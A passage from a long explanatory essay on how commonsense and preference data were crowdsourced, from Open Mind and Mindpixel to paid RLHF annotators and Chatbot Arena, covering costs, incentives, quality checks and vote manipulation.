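Open Mind could not assign topics to its contributors. When Singh announced the project on a newsgroup about books, he invited people to help build a computer with "the basic intelligence of a person" and suggested that the results would lead to more sociable software and human-like robots. Contributors got the satisfaction of helping and a database that anyone could use.

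A count from 2002 gives 456,195 items from 9,296 people:

456,195 ÷ 9,296 ≈ 49 items each

By 2004, about 14,000 people had contributed about 700,000 sentences to Open Mind, an average of 50 each. The number of contributors had grown by half while the average had barely changed, so the project seems to have grown more by attracting new people than by keeping existing contributors active. Contributions were probably uneven, with a small group of enthusiasts and many people who typed a few sentences and left, as is usual on volunteer sites.

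Contributors complained that the first site gave them no interesting feedback. They could enter dozens of facts without any sign that the computer had understood any of them. The second version, Open Mind Commons, therefore answered each entry with inferences drawn from it. This gives volunteers a reason to continue, but it also suggests what to type next, so the collection will tend to grow around subjects it already covers.

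People who volunteer out of interest also write about what interests them. Kushner found that one contributor, McKinstry, had entered "Houses don't eat pork", "Marvin Minsky was alive in 2001" and "McKinstry is competing with Push". All three were true, but only the first is common knowledge, and hardly anyone would need to be told it.

### Shares in Mindpixel

McKinstry offered 20 shares in his company for each submission. Techdirt's *Donate Your Brain to AI Science* also mentioned a referral program and remarked on "what motivates people these days". In the interview that timothy posted, McKinstry promised contributors voting rights in proportion to the data they supplied, on everything from how the project collected data to how it distributed research money. That money was to come from advertisements shown to the contributors.

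Singh objected on a newsgroup in September 2000 that the shares would never have any value and that McKinstry should have made the database public immediately. McKinstry replied that it was already available for noncommercial use. Stork, Singh's partner in Open Mind, recalled years later that they had expected people to stay away from a project that was "making some guy in Chile rich".

Singh was right about the shares. Kushner reports that McKinstry never found a commercial partner and apparently did not intend to keep his promises to the shareholders. Mindpixel still attracted nearly 50,000 contributors, more than three times as many as Open Mind had in 2004, and Kushner credits the share offer with much of the press coverage and the submissions. The offer can't explain the whole gap, because the two projects differed in other ways, including the ease of voting true or false.

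The average contributor submitted fewer items than at Open Mind:

1,500,000 ÷ 50,000 = 30 items each

Mindpixel required more work per item, because contributors had to make 20 judgments before each submission. The June 2001 totals suggest that few people judged more than they had to. The 355,000 items submitted by then would have required 7.1 million judgments, and the database held nearly 8 million. If the rule applied from the start, about nine in ten judgments were made to meet it. McKinstry rewarded people for submitting statements, although he needed judgments most, and the rule made up for that.

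Every submission earned the same reward, whether it was a joke or a serious statement. Kushner quotes items such as "Does me got bad grammar?" and "Is the Mindpixel project just a scam to make Chris McKinstry famous?" A commenter on Techdirt's article had quit soon after joining because they found it tedious to go through other people's junk. They also disliked that the site treated a nuclear physicist's vote like anyone else's.

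McKinstry defended the project on a mailing list where one critic, who had contributed about 100 times, called 99 percent of the results worthless. The critic blamed the rigid format and the lack of suggested topics. They had apparently been trying to do well, so greed for shares doesn't explain all the poor material.

### Games

Game designers tried to make answering the questions enjoyable in itself. In Verbosity, one player describes a secret word by filling in templates, and the other tries to guess it as quickly as possible. If the word is "fork", the first player might enter "It is used for eating", the kind of statement a contributor to Open Mind would have entered. The game collects the completed templates as data.

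But the player's aim is to get the partner to guess the word, not to teach a computer. A good clue for "fork" distinguishes it from a spoon or a plate, so a player has good reason to mention its prongs and little reason to say that it is a solid object. Verbosity therefore probably collects more distinctive facts than basic ones. It also tempts players to give clues, such as rhymes, that help the partner but add no useful knowledge.

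Cycorp's game, FACTory, showed players statements that Cyc had generated and asked whether they were true. Witbrock and colleagues had hoped that volunteers would keep reviewing such statements because so many were funny. One of the worse suggestions they cite is "Osama bin Laden is a triangle". FACTory also gave points for agreeing with other players, which can reward a person for guessing the popular answer instead of giving their own.

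How much people enjoyed the work depended on the task. At Cycorp, people who typed in the typical sizes of objects generally found it dull, while people who picked answers from a list, such as the products a café sells, enjoyed themselves. Witbrock and colleagues took no formal measurements and could not say whether the format, the subject or something else made the difference. Picking from a list was also fast. Reviewers using one such tool saw 609 suggestions an hour and accepted 414 of them as true.

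Games can produce a lot of data, but they can also encourage players to rush. By June 2008, players of three online word games had made nearly 800,000 entries, such as "car" for a type of vehicle. In a pet-raising game from 2009, players had to answer commonsense questions to get food for the pet, so those who wanted to get back to the pet had little reason to answer carefully.

### What a statement cost

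McKinstry thought paying experts was a waste. He wrote in July 2001 that a project could hire "nearly zero smart people" for a great deal of money or get a very large team of average people for almost nothing. He said that Mindpixel and Open Mind had together essentially duplicated Cyc's core effort in under a year. In *Re GAC* (McKinstry, 2001), he put the cost of each of Cyc's core rules at about $50.

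He gave no source for the $50, but the figure is easy to reconstruct. In the same message he quoted Cycorp's website as saying that Cyc had over a million hand-entered assertions, and two weeks earlier Hiltzik had reported that the project had cost $50 million. Together, these figures give about $50 per assertion. Hiltzik's article put the number of assertions at 1.4 million, which lowers the cost to about $36 each.

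| Date of the figures | Money spent | Person-years | Assertions | Cost per assertion | Assertions per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 (Lenat) | Not given | 100 | 1 million | – | 10,000 |
| 2001 (Hiltzik) | $50 million | 500 | 1.4 million | $36 | 2,800 |
| 2002 (Stanford Magazine) | $60 million | 600 | 1.5 million | $40 | 2,500 |
| 2025 (*Obituary for Cyc*) | $200 million | 2,000 | 30 million | $6.67 | 15,000 |

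The third row comes from Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), and the last from *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a blog post that quotes Liu's history of the project. McKinstry's $50 was therefore slightly too high for 2001. But the figures aren't really independent checks on each other, because all three money totals come to exactly $100,000 per person-year, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a sum taken from accounts.

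The number of assertions per person-year varies too much to reflect typing speed alone. Lenat's figures for 1995 imply about five assertions per working hour. Between 1995 and 2001, by these totals, Cyc gained only 400,000 assertions for another 400 person-years, or one every two hours. This may be partly because Cycorp's staff were by then also writing software and serving customers. Lenat's figure of a million may also have been too high. Stanford Magazine says that Cyc in 2002 had about three times as many assertions as the version a Stanford computer scientist tried in 1994, which would put the 1994 version at around half a million.

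After 2002, Cyc grew by 28.5 million assertions at a cost of $140 million, or about $5 each. Programs and simpler entry forms probably supplied most of the increase, since Cyc's ontologists can't have become 20 times faster at writing logic. A fact about a particular attack is also much easier to enter than a general rule.

Witbrock and colleagues report how fast people did several of these tasks, so the cost of the people can be separated from the cost of the format. At $100,000 for a year of 2,000 hours, an hour of work at Cycorp cost about $50. The table uses that rate for every task, although the people who did the simpler ones would have cost less.

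| Task | Output per hour | Cost per item at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| An expert writes rules in logic | About 3 rules | $17 |
| A reviewer checks rules that a program proposed | 1.5 correct rules, plus 7 that need minor editing | $6 |
| A lightly trained person fills in forms about attacks | 96 facts | 52 cents |
| A reviewer picks true facts from a program's suggestions | 414 facts | 12 cents |

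Most of the saving comes from giving people an easier task, even if their pay stays the same. Mindpixel was cheap for much the same reason. If each new statement took 20 seconds to type and each judgment took five seconds, one statement and its 20 judgments would take two minutes. At the US federal minimum wage of the time, $5.15 an hour, that work would cost about 17 cents. McKinstry could have paid everyone that wage and still collected statements for less than a hundredth of Cyc's cost per statement.

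A program could reason with Cyc's rules immediately, but nobody had a program that could do much with Mindpixel's sentences. McKinstry's claim to have duplicated Cyc's effort is fair at most as a rough count of entries, and even then the two volunteer projects together had well under Cyc's 1.4 million.

Expert knowledge cost far more to encode than common sense. In Project Halo, a test from the early 2000s, Cycorp and two other teams encoded part of a chemistry textbook at a cost of about $10,000 a page. A textbook page contains many facts that depend on one another, and the people who encode it have to understand the chemistry as well as the logic.

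### Wages for annotators

Most developers who train models on human feedback pay for it, by the hour or by the task. The early groups of paid workers were small. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of those who answered a voluntary survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and three quarters were under 35. Anthropic's 2022 dataset came from 115 annotators, who made an average of 1,473 comparisons each, while Open Mind's volunteers contributed an average of 49 items each.

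Paid projects get a great deal of work from a few people, so each person's habits affect the data more. An annotator who dislikes bullet points can affect thousands of comparisons, while a volunteer who makes 49 of half a million contributions has almost no effect.

An employer also chooses the annotators and tells them what to prefer. OpenAI chose its contractors partly by how closely their rankings and their flags for sensitive content matched those of its researchers. A contractor who wants more work has good reason to follow the company's written instructions over personal taste. This makes the data more consistent and is appropriate for training a model to the company's own standard, but the resulting votes are not a survey of what people like. Mindpixel's contributors were also an odd sample, but nobody told them which statements to call true.

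Piece rates add pressure to work fast. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize medical abstracts. They estimated that between 33 and 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. Writing a summary takes longer than making a simple comparison, so the temptation to use a model is greater. Even so, a developer who pays per item for human writing may get a model's writing instead.

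In the best-known labor dispute, *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, employed by a company named Sama, to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI needed the labels to train a filter that detects such text, which is a different use from ranking a chatbot's answers. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contract with Sama set a rate of $12.50. Workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. On those figures, they earned 5 to 12 cents a passage, and OpenAI paid 45 to 75 cents. Sama disputed the workload, saying the target was 70 passages. Several workers told the magazine the material had done them lasting psychological harm.

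In the United States, the main dispute has been over employment status. Annotators sued Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI, another large supplier of training data, in May 2025. They argued that the companies had misclassified them as independent contractors, who lack the right to overtime pay and other protections that employees have. Employment status also matters for the data, because contractors who may lose access to work without warning or explanation have little incentive to report that an instruction makes no sense.

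By 2025 part of the market had moved toward specialists. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train models, said in October 2025 that it paid more than 30,000 contractors an average of over $85 an hour, for a total of more than $1.5 million a day. That works out to nearly 18,000 hours of work a day, so these must mostly be part-time jobs. In the same month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its AI to build financial models. The month before, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 general annotators and announced that it would expand its team of specialists tenfold.

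Models had become good enough that an ordinary reader could no longer find the mistakes in many of their answers. A banker can spot a wrong assumption in a spreadsheet and write down how to check for it, so an hour of the banker's time is worth more to the developer than many hours of quick voting. The industry has returned to something like Cyc's way of hiring, at a similar hourly cost. Cyc's $50 an hour in 2001 is about $90 in 2025 money, though it included overheads that Mercor's average does not.

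Specialists bring their own bias. Those who take side jobs training AI may differ from others in their profession. A group of physicians can also agree on what a good answer contains while patients would want something shorter or kinder. High pay attracts people who know medicine or finance, but it doesn't make them better judges of questions on which the public disagrees.

### Volunteers and voters since 2023

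OpenAssistant, a project of the German nonprofit LAION, is the closest modern successor to Open Mind. Its organizers wanted a free alternative to ChatGPT and asked volunteers on the web to write the training data. Some volunteers typed requests, others replied as the assistant, and others rated or ranked the replies. In *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues report 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, from more than 13,500 people. The volunteers had a good cause, and the site's leaderboard added a little competition.

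Both projects promised to give the results away and depended on people who were already enthusiastic. In OpenAssistant's survey of its contributors, 89 percent of those who answered were male and the median age was 26. A small number of people wrote a large share of the messages. Such volunteers are likely to ask for help with programming more often than for help with a sick parent, so their conversations will give a model few examples of the second to train on. LAION's use of many languages broadened the group in one way but did not correct the imbalance in age or sex.

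Chatbot Arena gives visitors immediate replies to any request they type. The replies come from two unnamed models, which the site identifies after the visitor votes for the better reply. The site was free and often included models that people would otherwise have had to pay for. The organizers, then based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, used the votes to rank models and released some of the data for research. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in the site's first nine months or so.

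| Project | What people got | People | Contributions | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Mind, 2002 | Satisfaction, a public database | 9,296 | 456,195 items | 49 |
| Mindpixel, all years | Promised shares | Nearly 50,000 | About 1.5 million statements, plus votes | 30 statements |
| Anthropic's 2022 dataset | Wages | 115 | 169,352 comparisons | 1,473 |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | Satisfaction, a public dataset | Over 13,500 | 161,443 messages and 461,292 ratings | 12 messages and 34 ratings |
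| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | Free use of models | 90,000 | About 240,000 votes | 2.7 |

The work was spread differently across the projects in the table. Chatbot Arena had almost 800 times as many people as Anthropic's dataset but only about 40 percent more judgments, so no single visitor's taste matters much. The units differ too much to rank the projects by productivity, since writing a good reply takes far longer than clicking on one.

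Its visitors also have an advantage over paid annotators because they wrote the request themselves and know whether they wanted one line or a page. This avoids many of the disagreements over length and interpretation found in other datasets. But nobody gives them instructions or pays them to check facts, and a person who asks a question because they don't know the answer will have trouble noticing that a confident reply is wrong. Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, which again makes the sample narrow.

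The organizers found in 2024 that a response's length and formatting clearly affected the votes. When they adjusted for both, some models moved several places in the ranking. By then the votes were commercially important, so developers had a reason to pursue them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before it released Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality, even if every visitor votes honestly.

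Chatbot Arena became a company, LMArena, in 2025, and investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026. McKinstry had been right that enough votes from the public could support a valuable business, although LMArena sells evaluations of AI models and gives its voters no shares.

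## How bad answers were found and removed

Neither shares nor wages guarantee a careful answer. Developers can screen people before the work starts, or test them and compare them with each other during it. They have to delete any bad answers that get past both. The volunteer projects did little screening because they needed everyone they could get, while paying projects rely on it heavily.

### Screening people before they start

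For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked applicants to flag sensitive passages, rank answers and write replies to delicate requests. The rough cutoff was 75 percent agreement with its researchers on the flags and rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the replies. Meta gave applicants for Llama 2 a series of four tests. To pass one of them, applicants had to grade and rank answers in 31 questions and match the choices of Meta's team on more than 26.

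Meta's test is hard to pass if its questions resemble the comparisons annotators make at work. Someone who agrees with Meta's team three times in four, about as often as OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other, would have an 8 percent chance of passing, while someone who agrees nine times in ten would have an 81 percent chance. Meta probably chose clearer questions than annotators usually see, but the test must still have favored people who shared the team's taste or quickly learned to imitate it.

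Researchers' judgments are also an imperfect standard. When OpenAI trained a model to summarize text in 2020, its annotators agreed with its researchers about 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 73 percent. On a task like that, some of the researchers would fail a test that required 75 percent agreement. InstructGPT's screened annotators agreed with each other no more often than unscreened ones, but screening probably keeps out people who write badly or don't read instructions.

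### Catch trials and trust ratings

Open Mind let anyone contribute, and at first its team removed troublemakers' entries by hand. This is manageable when one vandal submits many bad entries, but not when thousands of people each make an occasional mistake. The team designed several automatic checks for later versions of the site.

One way to find bad answers was the catch trial, a question with a known answer, mixed in to test whether the respondent was careful and honest. A contributor might see "People can eat stones" among the statements awaiting review. If they accepted it, the site would have a reason to discount their other answers. One catch trial proves little because a person clicking at random gets half of them right, so a site might ask ten and require eight correct answers. A random clicker would then pass about 5 percent of the time, while someone who gets 95 percent of such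 questions right would pass about 99 percent of the time.

About half of the catch trials should be false. Otherwise a person can pass by answering "true" to everything, and the mouse-tracking experiment with Mindpixel's questions suggests that people lean toward "yes". Open Mind had few false statements to use as catch trials.

A trust rating records how reliable each contributor has been. The site can then accept a trusted person's statement after little review and ask several people to check a newcomer's. This saves work, but it requires people to return under the same name, and a vandal can start again with a new account. Under peer review, other contributors check an entry before the database uses it.

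The team's last idea was a program that would compare each new statement with those already in the database and flag any that seemed implausible, such as a claim that forks are animals. But the program could judge plausibility only by earlier entries. If contributors had entered many flying birds and no flightless ones, it might flag "Penguins cannot fly", although that statement is true and more useful than another example of a bird that flies.

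Data-labeling companies now use catch trials routinely and often call them gold questions. They work well for factual labels. They are harder to write for preference comparisons because two careful people may choose differently. A fair test needs a pair in which one answer is plainly worse, such as one that replies to a different question. Passing such a test shows that an annotator is reading the answers, but not that they judge well when two answers are close in quality. Companies have to keep replacing the questions because workers can share the answers.

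Survey researchers can test attention without asking a factual question. One check shows a row of blue circles that looks like a rating scale, with instructions to click somewhere else. Another places contradictory statements far apart in a questionnaire. A person who agrees with both "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk" is probably not reading.

### Mindpixel's use of the majority

Mindpixel relied on its users to check each other, and McKinstry considered this its main advantage over Open Mind. In a newsgroup argument that Kushner describes, McKinstry asked people to imagine Slashdot without its moderation system. In 2001 he said the contents of Cyc and Open Mind were "hearsay" until at least 20 people had judged each item.

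Accounts of the procedure differ. In the usual one, people had to judge 20 statements by others before they could submit one of their own. In Circa2000's *Teaching the Web to Think* (2001), they rated ten earlier statements for both "truth" and "value" after submitting. Ten statements with two ratings each also make 20 ratings, which might explain the difference, or McKinstry may have changed the rules. According to a Slashdot comment from September 2000, evidently by McKinstry, nothing entered the database without a stable response from a random sample of 30 users.

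That comment answered a user who had listed 20 submissions from the site. "Pizza is food" was among them, but so were "virgins make good sacrifices" and "What is the sky?", which cannot be true or false. The user thought a database with 10 percent garbage would never succeed. McKinstry replied that these were only candidates, and that people who entered garbage would harm only their own reliability rating.

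This is a good defense of the finished database, but it doesn't account for the work of cleaning it. If each item needs 20 or 30 judgments, users spend as much effort rejecting "What is the sky?" as confirming that pizza is food. One Slashdot user, frustrated by this, asked for a checkbox to mark an author as "clearly brain dead". In another reply, someone who was again evidently McKinstry promised filters that would let most people see only items above a chosen quality. The best-known surviving extract of the database has about 80,000 statements, or roughly one in 19 of those submitted.

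Mindpixel also lowered the status of users who consistently voted against the majority, and eventually excluded them. It did the same to people who kept submitting statements that others could not agree on. Comparing votes with the majority should catch people who click at random. If a typical statement has 90 percent support, an honest person will vote with the minority about one time in ten and a random clicker half the time, so a few dozen votes are enough to tell them apart, even with a lenient cutoff.

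Users could not answer "unknown". McKinstry believed that many statements that seem to have no stable answer do have one, which appears only when a group has to choose between true and false. He may have been right about some statements, but a user who had never heard of blue tits still had to guess whether they can fly, and a wrong guess counted against them just as a careless click did.

More seriously, a rule of this kind gives honest people a reason to misreport their opinions. In the 2008 experiment, 60 percent of participants said that murder is sometimes justifiable. A Mindpixel user who thought it never is, but expected most people to disagree, could protect their rating by voting "true". If everyone voted this way, the database would record what people expect others to say instead of what they think themselves. Most of Mindpixel's volunteers probably didn't care enough about their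 rating to do this, but annotators who lose work when they disagree with their colleagues have a much stronger motive.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, published a remedy in 2004 under the name "Bayesian truth serum". It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Each answer then earns

score = ln(share of people who gave the answer / share predicted)

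where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose 30 percent of people vote "false" on "Soup is a meal", and the predicted share was 20 percent. Each person who voted "false" earns ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the predicted share for "true" was 80 percent, the 70 percent who voted "true" earn ln(0.70 / 0.80), or about −0.13, even though they are the majority. The formula rewards an answer for being more common than people expected.

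A second score rewards accurate predictions, so people have no reason to distort them. In the soup example, predicting exactly 30 percent carries no penalty, while predicting 20 percent lowers the score by about 0.03.

Honesty pays because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone knows that either 10 or 40 percent of the public would deny that soup is a meal, and at first considers both equally likely. A person who denies it should then put an 80 percent chance on the higher figure, and a person who accepts it should put only a 40 percent chance on it. The first person expects 34 percent of people to deny it and the second expects 22 percent. If everyone else answers honestly, these are the scores each can expect:

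| What the person really thinks | Expected score for voting "true" | Expected score for voting "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Soup is a meal | 0.02 | −0.33 |
| Soup is not a meal | −0.12 | 0.17 |

Under Prelec's formula, people do better by answering honestly, whether or not they think soup is a meal. Someone who thinks it is not a meal expects to be in the minority, so a reward for agreement would lead them to vote "true". Prelec's formula instead rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. This person expects the minority to be larger than others have predicted, so they vote "false".

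Prelec proved that honesty is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest, but only under strong assumptions. The group must be large, and its members must start with the same beliefs about the public and revise them by the laws of probability. Two people must also draw the same conclusion about others if and only if they share the same opinion. Real respondents are unlikely to meet all these conditions. Honesty is also not the only stable outcome, because respondents would earn the same scores if they all swapped "true" and "false" in both their votes and their predictions.

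In a small panel, one vote can also change the score substantially. If one more person in a panel of 20 had voted "false" on soup, the share would have risen from 30 to 35 percent and the score from 0.41 to 0.56. Collecting predictions adds work to every item. Participants in Whiting and Watts's study of common sense gave something close to what the formula needs, but they predicted only which side most people would take, not what percentage.

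The formula works poorly for the obvious facts that the commonsense projects mostly aimed to collect. Suppose people predict that 1 percent will reject "People have heads", but 3 percent do so because they clicked carelessly. Each of those 3 percent scores ln 3, or about 1.10, because their answer was three times as common as predicted. A catch trial would have penalized them. The truth serum is better suited to opinions and private facts, for which nobody has an answer key.

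In the best-known practical test of the truth serum, which concerned private facts, John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed about 2,000 psychologists in 2012 on questionable research practices. They told some of the psychologists that more truthful answers, as measured by the truth serum, would mean a larger donation to a charity of their choice. In that group 1.7 percent admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6 percent in the other. The difference is in the right direction, but it rests on few confessions. The psychologists may also have responded to being told that their honesty was being scored, regardless of the formula.

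MIT Media Lab's *Honest Crowds*, a later project on survey incentives, argues that flat payments encourage people to finish as many surveys as possible, and proposes paying for information and honesty instead. For large training datasets, most developers still prefer screening and gold questions, which are easier to explain to workers.

### Answers written by AI

Since chatbots became widely available, annotators have been able to paste in a model's answer instead of writing their own. Such answers are harder to catch than nonsense because they are fluent and usually reasonable. In their 2023 test with summaries of medical abstracts, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West trained a classifier to tell human summaries from a model's and recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted text.

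A follow-up paper, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), tested ways to discourage workers from using language models. About 30 percent of workers used a model when they received no instructions about it. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this share by about half. But workers who were asked not to use a model also included fewer of the important keywords in their summaries. A developer may therefore get better summaries by allowing models, but cannot use those summaries to learn how people write.

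For *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed people on the research platform Prolific. About a third said they had used a language model to help them answer open-ended survey questions. The real share may be higher, since some people will not admit to this.

Catch trials do little to stop a competent model. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built a program that took surveys on its own while posing as an invented person. It passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks and cost about five cents per survey. Models have improved considerably since then, so it is now very difficult to write a check question that is easy for people but hard for machines.

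Comparing annotators with the majority may even make matters worse. Models tend to give similar answers, so annotators who consult them will agree with each other and may earn better ratings than a careful person with an opinion of their own. The problem is greatest for preference comparisons, where the annotator submits only a click, so a classifier has no text to examine. The annotator can also read the chatbot's verdict on another screen without pasting anything.

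Detection software can also mistake human writing for machine writing. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors flagged an average of 61 percent as machine-written. Newer detectors may be more accurate, but many annotators write in a second language, so a company that dismisses people based on a detector's result risks dismissing honest ones.

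In June 2025, the magazine *Inc.* reported on internal Scale AI documents about a project for Google. The documents described large numbers of unqualified contributors who had submitted spam, including text from chatbots, between 2023 and 2024. Scale AI disputed the report and said it had removed spam before anything reached the customer. Chatbot text wastes money even if it does no harm in training, because a developer can get a model's judgment directly for much less than an annotator's wage.

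### What ConceptNet removed afterwards

Many of the statements ConceptNet's builders inherited came from people who had long since left, so the builders could not test the contributors and had to filter the existing statements. Speer mentions rules for catching bad answers from the game Verbosity, and others for a few particularly unhelpful contributors and topic areas in Open Mind. Removing everything from one contributor is crude but fast, and it was possible because ConceptNet recorded where each link came from.

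ConceptNet 5.5.5 removed harmful assertions from "disruptive or confused" contributors, according to its release notes. The developers had filtered out some of these assertions before, but the filters stopped recognizing them after a change in how the network represented terms. A blocklist therefore needs testing after every such change.

Slurs from Wiktionary posed a different problem. The people who entered them had done nothing wrong, since a dictionary should explain that a word is an offensive term for some group. But ConceptNet reduced that explanation to a link between the slur and the ordinary word for the group, without the warning. Because the link worked in both directions, someone who looked up the ordinary word could get a list of hateful synonyms. Programs that learned word meanings from the network would pick up the same associations.

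For version 5.8, released in May 2020, Speer changed the program that reads Wiktionary so that it could recognize labels such as "offensive" and "slur" and leave out definitions that had them. The same method removed archaic and obsolete meanings without affecting a word's other meanings. A longer blocklist covered words that Wiktionary's editors had not labeled consistently. Speer checked many of the results, but could do so only in English, and asked users to report any remaining problems.

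The filtering caused no significant change in ConceptNet's scores on tests of word meaning, and Speer concluded that nothing of value had been lost. The similar scores also mean that those tests could not have revealed that the data contained slurs.

### Two audits of the results

In 2002 Open Mind's team had seven judges examine a sample of 3,009 items. The judges classified 12.3 percent as garbage and gave an average truth rating of 4.28 out of 5. If the sample was representative, about 56,000 of the 456,195 items collected by then were garbage.

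The sample was large enough to keep sampling error to about one percentage point either way, but how the judges understood "garbage" and "true" matters more. The headline figures came without a measure of agreement between the judges, so it is unclear whether a second panel would have thrown out the same items. The average truth score is also hard to interpret, because it would be 4.28 if 82 percent of the items scored 5 and the rest scored 1, and much the same if nearly every item were mostly true with a few exceptions. The average probably leaves out the garbage, since a string of random letters is neither true nor false. Counting each piece of garbage as a 1 would lower it to about 3.9.

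In 2012 Speer and Havasi had people rate statements from the sources that went into ConceptNet 5. People rated 58 percent of the statements from older versions of ConceptNet as true, compared with 36 percent of those from Verbosity, not counting "don't know" responses. Verbosity's low figure is not surprising, since its statements came from clues in a guessing game. A statement that people did not rate true may be vague or only sometimes true, rather than false.

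The 58 percent can't be compared directly with the average of 4.28 out of 5 because the two audits used different questions and samples. ConceptNet's program had also stripped words from the original sentences, so raters may have rejected some statements that were true as the contributor wrote them. The comparison between sources is more useful than either percentage because both sources were rated in the same study. It gave the developers a reason to filter Verbosity's answers more strictly, which they could not have learned from the size of each collection.

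### Manipulated votes in public rankings

Open Mind's vandals had little to gain, but AI companies have a commercial interest in Chatbot Arena's ranking. The site hides the models' names until visitors have voted, which is meant to prevent them from voting for a favorite. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that this protection is weak. More than 95 percent of the time, they could identify which model had written a reply. In a simulation with the site's data, an attacker who used this ability to vote for or against one model could change the ranking with about a thousand votes.

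An attacker can change a model's rank on Chatbot Arena without waiting for that model to appear. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) points out that any given model appears in only about 1 percent of the site's contests. But Bradley–Terry rankings like the site's connect the scores of all the models, so a vote between two models can also move a third up or down. In experiments based on about 1.7 million real votes, the researchers improved a model's position with only hundreds of carefully chosen votes of this kind.

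Rankings are most fragile where models are nearly tied. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing the two most influential votes from a public set of about 57,000 from Chatbot Arena was enough to change which model came first. When two models are that close, their order means very little, though a company can still advertise first place.

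The site's test for suspicious visitors resembles Mindpixel's exclusion rule. It compares a visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same models and flags people whose pattern is very unusual. In 2024 Chiang and colleagues reported that it caught up to 90 percent of known offenders and correctly cleared 60 to 70 percent of ordinary visitors. If 50 of every 1,000 visitors were cheating, the test would flag up to 45 of them along with about 300 honest people, so the organizers cannot ban everyone it flags. A careful attacker can also vote normally most of the time and cheat only when the favored model appears.

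Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with the site's developers on defenses that make an attack harder, such as requiring visitors to log in and limiting how often they can vote. These measures should stop pranksters but are less likely to stop a company with a commercial interest in the result. Even if each useful vote took ten minutes to obtain, a thousand would take about 170 hours, roughly a month's work for one employee.

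## Using human judgments to reward a machine

Cyc and ConceptNet stored knowledge for programs to look up, while McKinstry planned to use Mindpixel's votes as a fitness test for other programs. He explained the plan to skeptical readers of a mailing list in July 2001, and parts of it closely resemble how developers now use reward models.

### McKinstry's plan

The plan grew out of a yes/no version of the Turing test. In the interview that timothy posted, McKinstry recalls preparing a chatbot for the 1995 Loebner Prize, a Turing-test competition, and withdrawing when its founder added sound and video to the rules. He objected that one bit is enough to communicate intelligence, since a series of yes/no questions could detect a person locked in a box, and he called this the Minimum Intelligent Signal Test. By his account, he then asked the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky whether a neural network could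 learn to resemble a person from a database of such answers, and Minsky said yes, but the data "would have to be enormous".

A test with thousands of questions produces a score instead of a pass or a fail, which makes it useful for training. If one version of a program answers 30,000 of 50,000 questions as most people do, and another answers 30,100, a developer can keep the second, vary it and test again. Researchers who evolve programs this way call this measure a fitness test. McKinstry gave the example of evolving a copy of the Mona Lisa by comparing each attempt with the original, pixel by pixel. If you have only a random sample of the pixels, a larger sample will give you a better copy. Each mindpixel was meant to be one sample from the mind of an average person.

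McKinstry's messages to the list, together with an abstract that McKinstry posted in 2002, give the steps:

1. Volunteers judge statements, and the database records how likely a person is to call each one true.
2. A program learns to predict these values. McKinstry was experimenting with two kinds of neural network, and also proposed evolving programs automatically, with the database as their fitness test.
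3. The trained program estimates the truth of statements that nobody has judged, by comparing them with statements that people have.
4. The developer feeds it millions of random strings with the statistics of English. Most are garbage that it cannot classify as strongly true or strongly false. If it can classify one, and has never seen it before, that string is an "artificial thought".

McKinstry's best-known phrase, about rewarding and punishing an evolving program at machine speed, best fits the second step, in which the program changes until its answers match those in the database. Developers do much the same when they fit a reward model to recorded comparisons. The search for artificial thoughts is closer to the next stage of RLHF, in which the reward model scores material that no person has seen.

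| | McKinstry's plan | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Whether a statement is true | Which of two answers is better |
| What the learned score predicts | How far people would agree that a new statement is true | How strongly people would prefer a new answer |
| Where candidates come from | Random strings | A language model responding to a request |
| Which candidates succeed | Strongly true or strongly false ones | High-scoring ones only |
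| What the score changes | Which sentences the developer keeps | How the model behaves |
| Status | No reported test | In wide use |

The difference between truth and preference is smaller than the table suggests, because Mindpixel measured what people believe rather than what is true. In both cases, a program does well by matching what people say.

A larger difference is between collecting statements and changing behavior. A program could learn that nearly everyone accepts "You should help a lost child" without becoming any more likely to help one. RLHF rewards the model's own replies, so training changes what the model does when somebody asks for help.

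### The objections of July 2001

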